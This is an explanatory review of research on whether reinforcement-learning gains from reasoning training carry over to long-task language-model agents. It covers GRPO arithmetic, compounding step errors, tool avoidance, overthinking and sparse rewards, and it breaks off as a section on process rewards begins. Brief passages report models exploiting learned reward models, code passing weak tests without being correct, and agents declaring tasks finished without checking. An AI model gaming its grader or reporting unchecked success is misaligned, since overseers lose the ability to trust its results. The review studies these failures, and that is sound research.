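# Whether reinforcement learning gains from reasoning training carry over to language-model agents that work for long periods

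## Reasoning training, agents, and three meanings of transfer

In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning to improve a language model on self-contained problems, mostly mathematics and short programs. The model answers each problem in a single response, and a computer program marks the answer right or wrong. Since 2024, the method has brought large gains on mathematics competitions and programming contests.

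A language-model agent acts on something outside itself, such as a folder of code or a website, then observes the result and acts again. It may repeat this dozens or even thousands of times. How far the gains from reasoning training carry over to such agents is unsettled, partly because people mean different things by "carry over".

### How reasoning training works

Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly relied on human preferences. People compared pairs of answers, and developers trained a second network (a reward model) to predict their choices, then trained the language model to score well with that network. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly published family of models, replaced the reward model with a program that checks the answer and computes the reward, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For school mathematics problems, the program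 extracted the final number from the response and compared it with the known answer. A match earned 10 points and anything else earned none.

In each round of training, the model writes several answers to the same problem, which differ because it picks its words with some randomness. The checking program marks each answer. An optimisation step then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the answers that passed more probable and those that failed less probable.

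Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, did this at scale. They took a base model, which had learned only to continue text, and trained it for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question. The score of the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model saw no worked solutions during this training, and the reward depended only on the final answer and a simple layout rule, yet its responses grew longer and began to include checks and attempts at other approaches. The team did not use learned reward models in this training because they had seen language models exploit such models in large-scale runs. A checking program is harder to exploit, but *The Hitchhiker's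 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that code can still pass a weak set of tests without being correct.

Training also needs a rule for how strongly to push each answer up or down. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, first appeared in the earlier DeepSeekMath paper. GRPO scores each answer against the other answers in its group. If answer i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is:

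Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model makes four attempts and one succeeds, giving rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. (Some software divides by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation, which gives 0.5 here and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5.) Training then raises the probability of every word in the successful answer and lowers the probability of the words in each failed answer, in proportion to the size of the answer's advantage. Two other terms in the formula limit how far a single update can move the model and penalise drift from a reference copy.

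A lone success has a larger advantage in a larger group. In a group of sixteen, the size DeepSeek used, its advantage is 3.87, so rare successes on hard problems have the strongest effect on training. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal, which becomes a serious problem on long tasks.

### What an agent does

Suppose a user reports that a calendar program crashes whenever an event falls on 29 February, and a developer hands the report to an agent. The agent runs a command to search the code for where the program handles dates, which returns eleven lines from four files. It opens the likeliest file, finds a function that adds one year to a date, and writes a short script that triggers the crash. It edits the function and reruns the script, which now finishes. Then it runs the project's tests, and one that used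 to pass now fails because another part of the program relied on the old behaviour. The agent changes that part too, reruns the tests and submits its work. *SWE-agent* (2024), which describes an early system for such repairs, divides the job into much the same stages: locating the fault, editing the code and testing the result.

A turn is one cycle of reasoning, action and observation. A trajectory is the full sequence of turns in one attempt, and a task's horizon is the number of actions it requires. (The research organisation METR uses "time horizon" for a different measure, in human working time.) In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) write a trajectory as an instruction followed by pairs of actions and observations, where each action contains both the model's reasoning and its command. The trajectory stops when the task ends or the agent reaches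 a turn limit, which in their training runs ranged from 5 turns for answering questions with a search engine to 30 for household chores in a text simulator.

The model only produces text. A program around it, the harness, supplies its tools and prompts, carries out its commands, and controls how much of the history it receives at each turn. *SWE-MILE* (2026) contrasts SWE-agent, which offers special commands for searching, viewing and editing code, with mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a general command line. Agentless, also in the comparison, replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of locating, repairing and validating, and still gets competitive results. A score on an agent benchmark therefore depends on both the model and the harness.

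The repair task is longer than a competition problem, and the agent's actions also change the situation it works in. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the one-response setting as a single-step decision process in which the model receives a prompt and responds, and then the episode ends. R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words) in that step, but nothing outside the response changed while it wrote, so it could drop a bad line of argument by writing a few more words. An agent that overwrites the wrong file has to take its next action with that file changed.

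A competition problem also contains everything the solver needs. The calendar agent never sees the whole program, only the lines it asks for, so it has to decide what to ask for. This is called partial observability. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes an environment with a true state that the agent observes only partially, so the agent chooses each action from the history of observations and actions so far. Problems with complete statements give a model no practice at looking for missing information. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that agents still struggled where they had to seek out relevant information themselves, or where the environment gave no clear feedback.

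Grading also differs between reasoning training and agent training. In reasoning training, a program compares an answer with a key or runs a short piece of code. For an agent, the grader usually checks the final state of the environment, for example by running tests on the repaired calendar program. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), a framework for training agents, the environment returns one score between 0 and 1 after the last turn. A score given at the end of a trajectory is an outcome reward, and GRPO can use it with almost no change. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) sample several whole trajectories for one task, compute the advantages as before, and give every action in a trajectory the same advantage. If one calendar repair in four succeeds, each of its actions gets an advantage of 1.73, including any search that didn't help.

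### The arithmetic of length

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failed step ruins the task, an agent completes a T-step task with probability p^T. At 99% per step, it finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. To finish half the time, it needs about 99.3% per step.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to show that the success rate falls to s after ln(s) / ln(p) steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5% the figure is 138, and at 99.9% it is 693. The gain from 99% to 99.5% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the agent can manage. So even a modest effect of reasoning training on agents could matter a great deal, provided that it makes each step more reliable.

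Discouragingly, the same formula also implies that success rates fall quickly as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gives the rule of thumb that doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) points out that when errors cannot be undone, no constant error rate can support ever longer tasks. To keep a 50% chance of success, the error rate has to shrink about as fast as the task grows, from 0.7% per step at 100 steps to 0.07% at 1,000.

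Agents violate the assumption that errors are independent, in ways that can raise or lower their success rates. Recovering from errors raises them. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of those errors, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and it finishes 100 steps about 90% of the time instead of 37%. METR's staff read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much more often than GPT-4, which tended to repeat the action that had failed.

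Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that pairs words with numbers, then one word per turn to look up and add to a running total. Almost all the models were near perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the conversation history, and the more they planted, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell. Accuracy also fell somewhat with a flawless history, so a long context lowers accuracy even without earlier errors. The effect of earlier errors matters only on tasks that allow recovery from a first error, because it makes that recovery less likely.

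Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce a correct result instead of a plausible continuation of the text so far, which would be a benefit of reasoning training for agents. Alternatively, the models may have worked out each turn afresh because the set-up removed their reasoning from earlier turns. Removing the earlier history also helped the models that did not reason, which suggests that this second explanation could account for at least part of the result.

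On realistic tasks, it is hard to tell whether an agent's failure rate rises or falls as it works. In 2025 Ord found that a constant rate fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve did, and took this as a sign that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. In 2026 he concluded instead that the rate falls during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that curves of success against task length cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent has 99.9% reliability per step on half of its tasks and 98% on the other half. Its average success is 66% at 50 steps and 52% at 100. A constant failure rate that gave 66% at 50 steps would give only 43% at 100, so the agent seems to become more reliable during a task, although its reliability per step never changes on any task.

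### Three questions about transfer

The claim that reasoning gains "carry over" to agents can mean any of the following:

- (a) A model that developers trained only on reasoning problems acts better as an agent.
- (b) The same training method works when developers apply it inside agent environments.
- (c) What a model learns in those environments reaches other environments and longer tasks.

To answer (a), a researcher needs two models that differ only in their reasoning training, both run on the same agent tasks in the same harness. Such pairs are scarce. R1-Zero and its base model come close, since Guo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model and rewarded only rule-checked answers. But R1-Zero followed instructions poorly, scoring 46.6% on a standard test against 83.3% for the finished DeepSeek-R1. An agent that ignores the harness's required format can fail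 however well it reasons.

The finished R1 has the opposite problem, because its developers also used other kinds of training. Its score on Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing benchmark, rose from 25.6% to 44.8% after they fine-tuned the model on example responses, a gain they attribute to added general text and code-engineering data. The reinforcement learning that followed added another 8.5 points. Anyone who compared only the finished model with its starting point would attribute both gains to reinforcement learning.

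The comparison for (b) is simpler. Researchers test the same model before and after reinforcement learning in an environment, using tasks from that environment that were left out of training. Xi and colleagues did this in five simulated environments. In ALFWorld, a household simulator, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scored 26.6% before training and 92.0% after. A gain that large shows that the method works in ALFWorld, but not whether the model became a better agent in general or only at ALFWorld tasks.

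That falls under (c), and the evidence has to come from a held-out environment, one not used in training. Liu and colleagues observe that much of the published evidence for generalisation from reinforcement learning concerns new tasks in familiar environments, which bears on (b). They train in one of four environments and test in the other three. Even so, a clean test is difficult to arrange. Their starting model almost never succeeded in two of the four, which left nothing to measure, so they first trained it briefly with reinforcement learning in one and then used expert demonstrations from the other. As a result, neither environment was entirely new to the model.

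The part of (c) about longer tasks needs a different test, in which only the length of the task changes and not its kind. The running-total task of Sinha and colleagues allows this, but collections of realistic tasks generally don't, because their long tasks differ in kind from their short ones and may be harder for reasons other than length.

Results from frontier models, the most capable at a given time, cannot isolate (a), because these models receive both kinds of training. Guo and colleagues wrote that R1 could not use tools such as search engines, and that they expected to fix this in the next version because a reinforcement learning environment for tool use is not hard to build. Zhang and colleagues point to OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, as a model that already combined reasoning with tool use. When a newer model beats its predecessor at long tasks, the improvement may come from reasoning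 training, practice in agent environments, a better harness or a larger base model. Size alone can make a large difference. On the running-total task, larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, even where the smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single turn.

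## How models trained only on reasoning behave as agents

Reasoning training on one kind of problem can improve a model's answers to other kinds. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter base model Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, using a program to check its answers. The problems contained almost no programming, yet the model's score rose from 58.5% to 82.9% on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and from 44.1% to 61.1% on MBPP, a similar set.

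The mathematics may have mattered less than it appears from these figures. The team also trained the base model on open-ended chat requests, using a learned reward model that scored responses without reference answers, and the HumanEval score rose almost as much, to 82.3%. Many kinds of reinforcement learning may bring out coding ability that a base model already has. The transfer was also uneven. Mathematics training left the score on graduate-level science questions unchanged at 43.4%, while chat training raised it to 49.0%.

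In all of these tests, the model receives a complete problem and gives a single response. The results are more mixed for question (a), which concerns models that have to act and respond to what happens.

### Tool avoidance

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, gave models a code interpreter, which runs a program the model writes and returns the output. They then trained the models with agentic RL, using a variant of GRPO. One starting model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, reasons at length before it answers. It scored well from the start but hardly ever called the interpreter, and its average number of calls fell to zero during training.

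This happened even though the reward included a small bonus for each tool call. GRPO compares attempts within a group, so the bonus has no effect when none of them calls a tool. That could explain why the model didn't learn to use the interpreter, but it doesn't explain why the model stopped making the few calls it made early on.

A model can reasonably skip a tool when it can solve the problem without it. Yu and colleagues point out that long-reasoning models call search engines when a question needs facts they lack. The calendar repair in the previous section is closer to that case, because the model has to open the file to know what is in it. Skipping tools is more dangerous when a model can write a plausible but wrong answer that a quick check would have caught.

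To try to fix this, the researchers fine-tuned the thinking model before the reinforcement learning on complete examples of problem-solving with tools, from a set of about 3,000. The model then used the interpreter readily, still reasoned well, and did much better in the reinforcement learning that followed. However, its final performance only matched that of an ordinary instruction-following model. Yu and colleagues suggest that the thinking model had to learn to use tools while unlearning its habit of working everything out internally, and that these two tasks interfered with each other.

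On this evidence, long-reasoning training gave no lasting advantage, even on contest problems, where it should help most. But the comparison may not isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the instruction-following model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, may well have had some too. It scored 47.4% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) without tools, against 28.8% for the far larger DeepSeek-V3.

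Reasoning also seems to help once a model does act. Among the models that Yu and colleagues trained with tools, the strongest wrote more before each call and made fewer calls, over 70% of which succeeded. Weaker models called the interpreter frequently, after little reasoning, and their calls failed more often.

### Repeated answers

When an action fails, an agent has to try something else. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*. A model has up to five turns to answer a mathematics question. After a wrong answer, it receives a message such as "try again", which indicates only that the answer was wrong. The researchers call an answer "effective" if the model has not already given it in the same conversation.

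They trained a model with reinforcement learning on single responses and looked at the questions it got wrong five times in a row. In about 70% of these cases, it gave the same answer all five times. They also compared published models before and after such training, and the share of effective answers fell in every case:

| Training algorithm | Model size (parameters) | Effective answers before | Effective answers after |
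|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 32 billion | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| PPO | 7 billion | 57.6% | 51.7% |
| Dr. GRPO | 1.5 billion | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| GRPO | 0.5 billion | 34.0% | 24.3% |

The models in the table differ in size as well as in algorithm, so the figures cannot show which algorithm does the most damage.

Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute the repetition to training, which concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. If a model gives answer y with probability q(y), two independent attempts match with probability Σ q(y)². That probability is 0.1 with ten equally likely answers, and at least 0.81 if training moves 90% of the probability onto one of them. This is desirable when the favoured answer is right, but when it is wrong, the model will keep giving it unless it uses the feedback. Training on single responses contains no feedback to learn from.

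The 70% figure probably overstates the problem a little, because the count excluded any question the model answered correctly at least once, and a model that varied its answers was more likely to get one right.

A fairly small amount of training changed the behaviour. The team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 200 steps on the same kind of mathematics problems, but allowed it five turns per problem, telling it to "try again" after each wrong answer. Its success rate was up to 14% higher than that of a model trained on single responses. In a run that penalised repetition, the share of effective answers rose from 80% to over 90%.

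Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* that this comparison was unfair. The multi-turn model made its attempts within one conversation, where it could rule out answers that had already failed, while the single-turn model could not see its earlier attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct both ways on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and gave both versions eight turns in one conversation. The two scored about the same over eight turns, but the multi-turn version was worse at answering in a single turn. They conclude that training on single responses is enough for tasks with complete information.

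The two sets of results may be compatible. In the "try again" study, the single-turn version of the same model solved 93% of GSM8K problems, which left little room for revision to help. Liu, Song and colleagues also report testing at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks its most likely next word, so eight separate attempts should score little better than one. Yet their single-turn model scored about as well on eight separate attempts as on eight turns of conversation. If the temperature applied to both tests, the extra turns barely improved its score, and it kept pace only by being right more often the first time. Agents rarely have complete information at the start, so they cannot rely on being right the first time.

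### Thinking in place of acting

Repairing real software is much closer to what agents do in practice. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of reported faults in real software projects, using one harness for all of them. They looked for three kinds of behaviour:

- writing ever longer plans while making little progress in the environment;
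- issuing several dependent actions at once, without waiting to see whether the first had worked;
- stopping because the model had concluded, without checking, that the task was finished or hopeless.

The study calls these behaviors overthinking, which it defines as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored each trajectory for overthinking from 0 to 10 without being told whether the repair had succeeded. Its scores correlated strongly with those of four human experts on a sample of 20 trajectories.

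Across 3,908 trajectories (the paper's abstract gives 4,018), reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for the other models. Among reasoning models, the repair success rate was about 7.9 percentage points lower for each additional point of overthinking, and the score accounted for 89% of the variation in success rate. Among the other models, the success rate was about 15.9 percentage points lower for each additional point, and the score accounted for 84% of the variation.

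These correlations do not show that reasoning training harms agents. Smaller models overthink more and also repair less, so general weakness could cause both. The gap between reasoning models and others mostly disappears when similar models are compared. DeepSeek-R1 scored similarly to DeepSeek-V3, which is the same size and comes from the same base model. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 2.28, and Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size from the same developer, scored 2.31.

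The gap was wide among smaller models. Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's responses averaged 6.7, against 5.0 for Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes. But the fine-tuned models learned to reason by imitation, without reinforcement learning of their own, so their scores provide little evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning.

The name "overthinking" is also misleading, because more reasoning did not increase it in OpenAI's o1. The model's overthinking score was 2.43 at its high reasoning setting and 2.77 at its low one. It repaired 29.1% of faults at the high setting and 21.0% at the low one.

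Comparing attempts by the same model is a better test of whether overthinking matters, because it rules out general differences between models. When Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 twice at the low setting and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, success rose from 21.0% to 27.3%. However, the judge that assigned the scores read the whole trajectory, including any error messages, so its scores may have reflected signs of failure as well as overthinking.

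The interface made a larger difference than any of this. With native function calling, a model issues its actions as structured calls in a format its developer supports, instead of writing commands according to instructions in the prompt. Switching to function calling raised o1's success rate from 29.1% to 47.7% and cut its overthinking score from 2.43 to 1.05. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general test of tool use, it raised o1's score only from 36% to 41%, so the researchers doubt that it explains the whole improvement. Still, if a model fails a task with one interface and succeeds with another, it had the reasoning ability the task requires.

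### Carrying out a long plan

The best evidence that reasoning training helps agents comes from tasks where the model doesn't have to decide what to do. Sinha and colleagues separate planning (choosing the steps) from execution (carrying them out). An agent booking a flight might plan to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply discounts, and then choose one. With a perfect plan, it could still make an execution error, such as misreading the baggage allowance on the fortieth flight.

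The running-total task described in the previous section tests only execution, because the words in each turn provide the plan and the dictionary provides the knowledge. Seeing its own mistakes made a model more likely to make another, which the researchers call self-conditioning. The Qwen3 reasoning models did not show this effect.

Larger models can handle a long history, but they still become less accurate when that history contains errors. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all answering without written reasoning, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Their accuracy fell as the researchers inserted more errors.

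Writing out the reasoning doesn't seem to be enough to stop self-conditioning either. It persisted when Sinha and colleagues prompted ordinary models to reason step by step, even when the researchers supplied artificial reasoning for the earlier turns. This suggests that training to reason contributes something that prompting does not. A cleaner history, the other explanation given earlier, is still possible, because the prompted models stopped reasoning when the researchers removed the reasoning from earlier turns.

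It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning produced these results. Sinha and colleagues describe the Qwen3 reasoning models as trained with reinforcement learning. But according to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters got their reasoning mode from supervised fine-tuning and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so some of their results may come from behavior copied from a larger model.

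The researchers also measured how many steps a model can carry out within one turn. They gave it lists of words to add up all at once, and looked for the longest list it could get right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six words. R1 managed more than 100. Among the other reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

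R1 and V3 share a base model, so comparing them comes close to testing question (a). But the comparison overstates the effect of training, because V3 had to answer directly while R1 could write at any length, and prompting ordinary models to reason also let them handle considerably longer lists. Addition is also unusual because a network can in principle do much of it in parallel. The team repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel, and found the same pattern. Without written reasoning, the models could not multiply even two matrices.

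The ability to execute many steps in one turn may not carry over to many turns. Qwen3-32B did worse when the same number of steps was spread over more turns, even though each turn was then simpler. Asking the Qwen3 reasoning models to recheck the running total at every turn barely helped, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

To see whether self-conditioning occurs outside the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs. They judged that something like it occurred in 48% of failures in ALFWorld (the household simulator), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 20% in GAIA (a set of questions for AI assistants). These estimates are rough, because people can often disagree about which step in a realistic task was the mistake. They do suggest that resistance to self-conditioning would help real agents, if that resistance carries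 over to realistic tasks.

The running-total task doesn't test exploration, because the model never chooses its next action. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tests it with a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. The paper reports that DeepSeek-R1 came close to human performance and repeated combinations less often than traditional language models did. It still did worse than o1, and tried more new combinations that failed than either o1 or human players did. This contrasts with the repeated answers to mathematics questions, and suggests that reasoning models can explore when a task clearly requires it. But the paper compared R1 with other language models in general, so the result doesn't show how much of R1's advantage came from reasoning training.

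### Scores after each training stage

Developers can test a model after its reasoning training and again after later stages, which outsiders usually cannot do. The preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo et al., 2025) attributes R1-Zero's limited performance in writing and open-domain question answering to its narrow training on reasoning. Neither is an agent task, but the results show that a model can improve greatly on contest problems without improving as much at other tasks.

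Cuadron and colleagues note that R1 performs about as well as V3 on software-engineering benchmarks, and that R1's training did not include extensive reinforcement learning on such tasks. So training that greatly raised R1's mathematics scores did little to improve its repair of real programs. This fits the stage results in the previous section, where R1's largest gain in code editing came when its developers fine-tuned it on a broader set of examples.

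After training the Qwen3 models on reasoning, the developers merged the thinking and non-thinking modes, then ran reinforcement learning on general tasks. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) found that this last stage improved the models' abilities as agents in both modes. Over the two stages, however, scores in thinking mode fell on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam, and on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming. The developers suspect that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the models' specialised skill at hard problems, and they accepted the loss to make the models more versatile.

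Agent ability could therefore still improve after reasoning training, even while reasoning scores fell. The reasoning stage may also have contributed to agent ability. To find out whether it did, the developers would have to compare agent scores from before and after that stage.

### Missing habits or missing ability

Reasoning models might do poorly as agents because they lack a few habits, such as calling a tool, waiting for the result, or changing course after a failure. If so, a little training should fix the problem, and their reasoning should then give them an advantage. They might instead lack abilities that reasoning problems never exercise, such as working out which information is missing. Those would presumably take much more training to acquire.

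Several results support the explanation that models lack the habits needed to work as agents. The instruction-following model in Yu and colleagues' experiments scored 47.4% on the 2025 AIME without tools but only 16.3% with them. Since it could solve more of the problems without tools, the drop must come from how it used them. Fine-tuning on examples of tool use raised its score with tools to 29.8%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 70.0%. The large effects of function calling on o1 and of brief "try again" training on a small Qwen model also support this explanation.

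*EnvFactory* (2026) is a more recent example, although its starting models had mixed training rather than reasoning training alone. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on examples of tool use raised its score on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard from 33.5% to 44.25%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 48.5%, so fine-tuning produced about 70% of the total gain.

The same training left most harder tasks unsolved. Qwen3-4B improved from 25.25% to 30.13% on τ²-Bench and from 7.67% to 16.00% on VitaBench, two benchmarks that involve conversation as well as tools. A model twice the size reached only 18.67% on VitaBench. Because these models had already learned from both examples and practice, their remaining failures are hard to attribute to a missing habit.

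After Yu and colleagues repaired their thinking model, it used tools readily but still did not outperform the instruction-following model. This result also counts against the idea that only habits are missing. If that were true, the thinking model's stronger reasoning should have put it ahead. Yu and colleagues suggest that old habits continued to interfere, which would fit the idea, but they did not test this explanation separately.

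Missing habits most plausibly explain much of the failure on short tasks, where a model can reason to the answer once it starts to act. There is too little evidence to say whether the same is true of long tasks. Apart from the software repairs, most of these experiments involve a handful of turns or a long series of trivial ones, and much of the evidence concerns small models or models from 2024 and early 2025. If habits are the main obstacle, a few thousand good examples may be enough to turn a reasoning model into a capable agent. But a model that lacks the abilities has to practise on long tasks, where it may fail every attempt, so that GRPO has no successes to reinforce.

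## Sparse rewards: how little one final grade teaches

A GRPO group is useless for training when its attempts all pass or all fail. If each attempt passes with probability q, all G attempts in a group pass with probability q^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − q)^G. The chance that a group provides no training signal is therefore:

q^G + (1 − q)^G

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, calculate the chance that all eight attempts in a group get the same grade. It is 43% when the model passes one attempt in ten, and 66% when it passes one in twenty. It is also 66% when the model passes nineteen in twenty, which makes it hard to turn a fairly reliable agent into a very reliable one. On long tasks, though, the usual problem is that nearly every attempt fails.

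### A hundred steps at 95%

Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task. Over 100 steps, its success rate is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. In a group of eight attempts, all eight fail about 95% of the time, which provides no signal. Developers therefore have to run about 170 attempts for each group the model can learn from.

The information in a pass/fail grade depends on how predictable the grade is. In bits, it is at most:

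H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

An agent that passes half the time gets one bit per attempt. The agent in the example gets about 0.05 bits, because the grade is almost always a fail. The same agent does much better on shorter tasks:

| Steps in the task | Success rate | Groups of eight with no signal | Bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35.8% | 3% | 0.94 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 53% | 0.39 |
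| 100 | 0.6% | 95% | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.004% | 99.97% | 0.0006 |

A 100-step attempt yields about an eighteenth as much information as a 20-step one and takes five times as many actions, so it provides about one-ninetieth as much information per action.

Real task sets provide less signal than these figures suggest, because their tasks vary in difficulty. If a model passes 20% of attempts on half of its tasks and none on the other half, its average pass rate is 10%, but 58% of its groups provide no signal, compared with 43% when every task has a 10% pass rate.

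Larger groups help, but they take far more compute. The agent in the example would need about 117 attempts at a task for an even chance of at least one success. Some training methods discard the groups with no signal and sample more tasks to replace them. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, point out that this discards most of the batch on long tasks. They add that a group with a single success is not much better, because every failure gets the same negative advantage, whether the agent nearly finished or never got started.

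The arithmetic also suggests that reasoning training could help agents indirectly, by making later reinforcement learning on the agent's task more effective. If reasoning training raised the example agent's reliability from 95% to 99% per step, the share of groups with no signal would fall from 95% to about 3%. The model might still be a mediocre agent, but reinforcement learning on the task would work. A test of question (a) would miss most of this benefit because it measures only how well the model acts after reasoning training.

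### Bits per token

Ord makes a broader version of the argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He compares reinforcement learning with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text.

In pre-training, the model learns from every token. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but most tokens are partly predictable, and Ord estimates that each one provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pre-training. As a rough check, he assumes GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, which could hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. Dividing the bits by the tokens also gives about 3 bits per token.

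In reinforcement learning with a pass/fail grade, the model gets at most one bit of information per attempt. Ord estimates that the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 used more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, so they got less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents, he starts from METR's tests of OpenAI's o3, which allowed about 16 million tokens per task, including the text the model read. He guesses that the model would write about a million of those tokens, so an agent trained on such tasks would get less than one bit per million tokens it writes. That is on the order of a millionth of what pre-training provides for the same amount of computation.

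Even this assumes that the agent succeeds about half the time. An agent with the 0.6% success rate in the example would get a twentieth as much.

The figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some are guesses, since the leading companies rarely publish the length of their training attempts. Ord acknowledges that a model may not absorb all the information it is given, that grades for partial success could convey more than one bit, and that much of the text on the internet is hardly worth learning. He still thinks a gap this large must have practical effects. His best guess is that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks they practise, but that these gains spread less widely than gains from pre-training did. This prediction concerns question (c), and information theory alone cannot settle it.

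### What a few bits can do

Reinforcement learning has produced large improvements despite this arithmetic, sometimes within a few hundred training steps. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, argues that this is possible because all of the small amount of information in a grade concerns success, while most of the much larger amount that pre-training supplies about how text continues is irrelevant to whether an agent completes a task.

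The essay's main evidence is a comparison between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts. Fine-tuning gives a training signal at every token, so by a simple count of bits it should easily beat reinforcement learning. According to the essay, which gives no figures, it does worse in practice.

A little information can be enough to select a behaviour the model already has. Picking one strategy out of 1,024 takes only 10 bits. The agent in the example could in principle get those 10 bits from about 190 attempts, if it already used the right strategy some of the time.

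Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, for 108 steps of 128 attempts each. Pass/fail grades for all 13,824 attempts would contain less than two kilobytes of information. The team instead gave partial credit, which could carry somewhat more. The model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark that asks for new features in existing software, rose from 31.0% to 43.4%.

The claim that a grade is all signal is weakest for long tasks, where GRPO also reinforces the useless actions in a successful trajectory. The essay itself accepts that reinforcement learning can change a model only a little, and agrees with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a model must first reach a reasonable pass rate by other means. Ordinary internet text contains few examples of agents at work, so developers add a stage called mid-training, in which the model continues to predict text, but from data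 that resembles its later tasks.

Even if reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computation as pre-training for the same gain, each further tenfold increase in computation would still improve performance by as much as it does in pre-training. That improvement shrinks only if the inefficiency grows during training, which can happen when attempts get longer, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did. If their length grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, 100 times the computation allows only 10 times as many attempts. Developers who move on to longer and longer agent tasks should expect this kind of growth.

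### When grading each step would help

The obvious remedy is a process reward, which grades the steps as well as the result. Theoretical results on how much this should help depend heavily on their assumptions.

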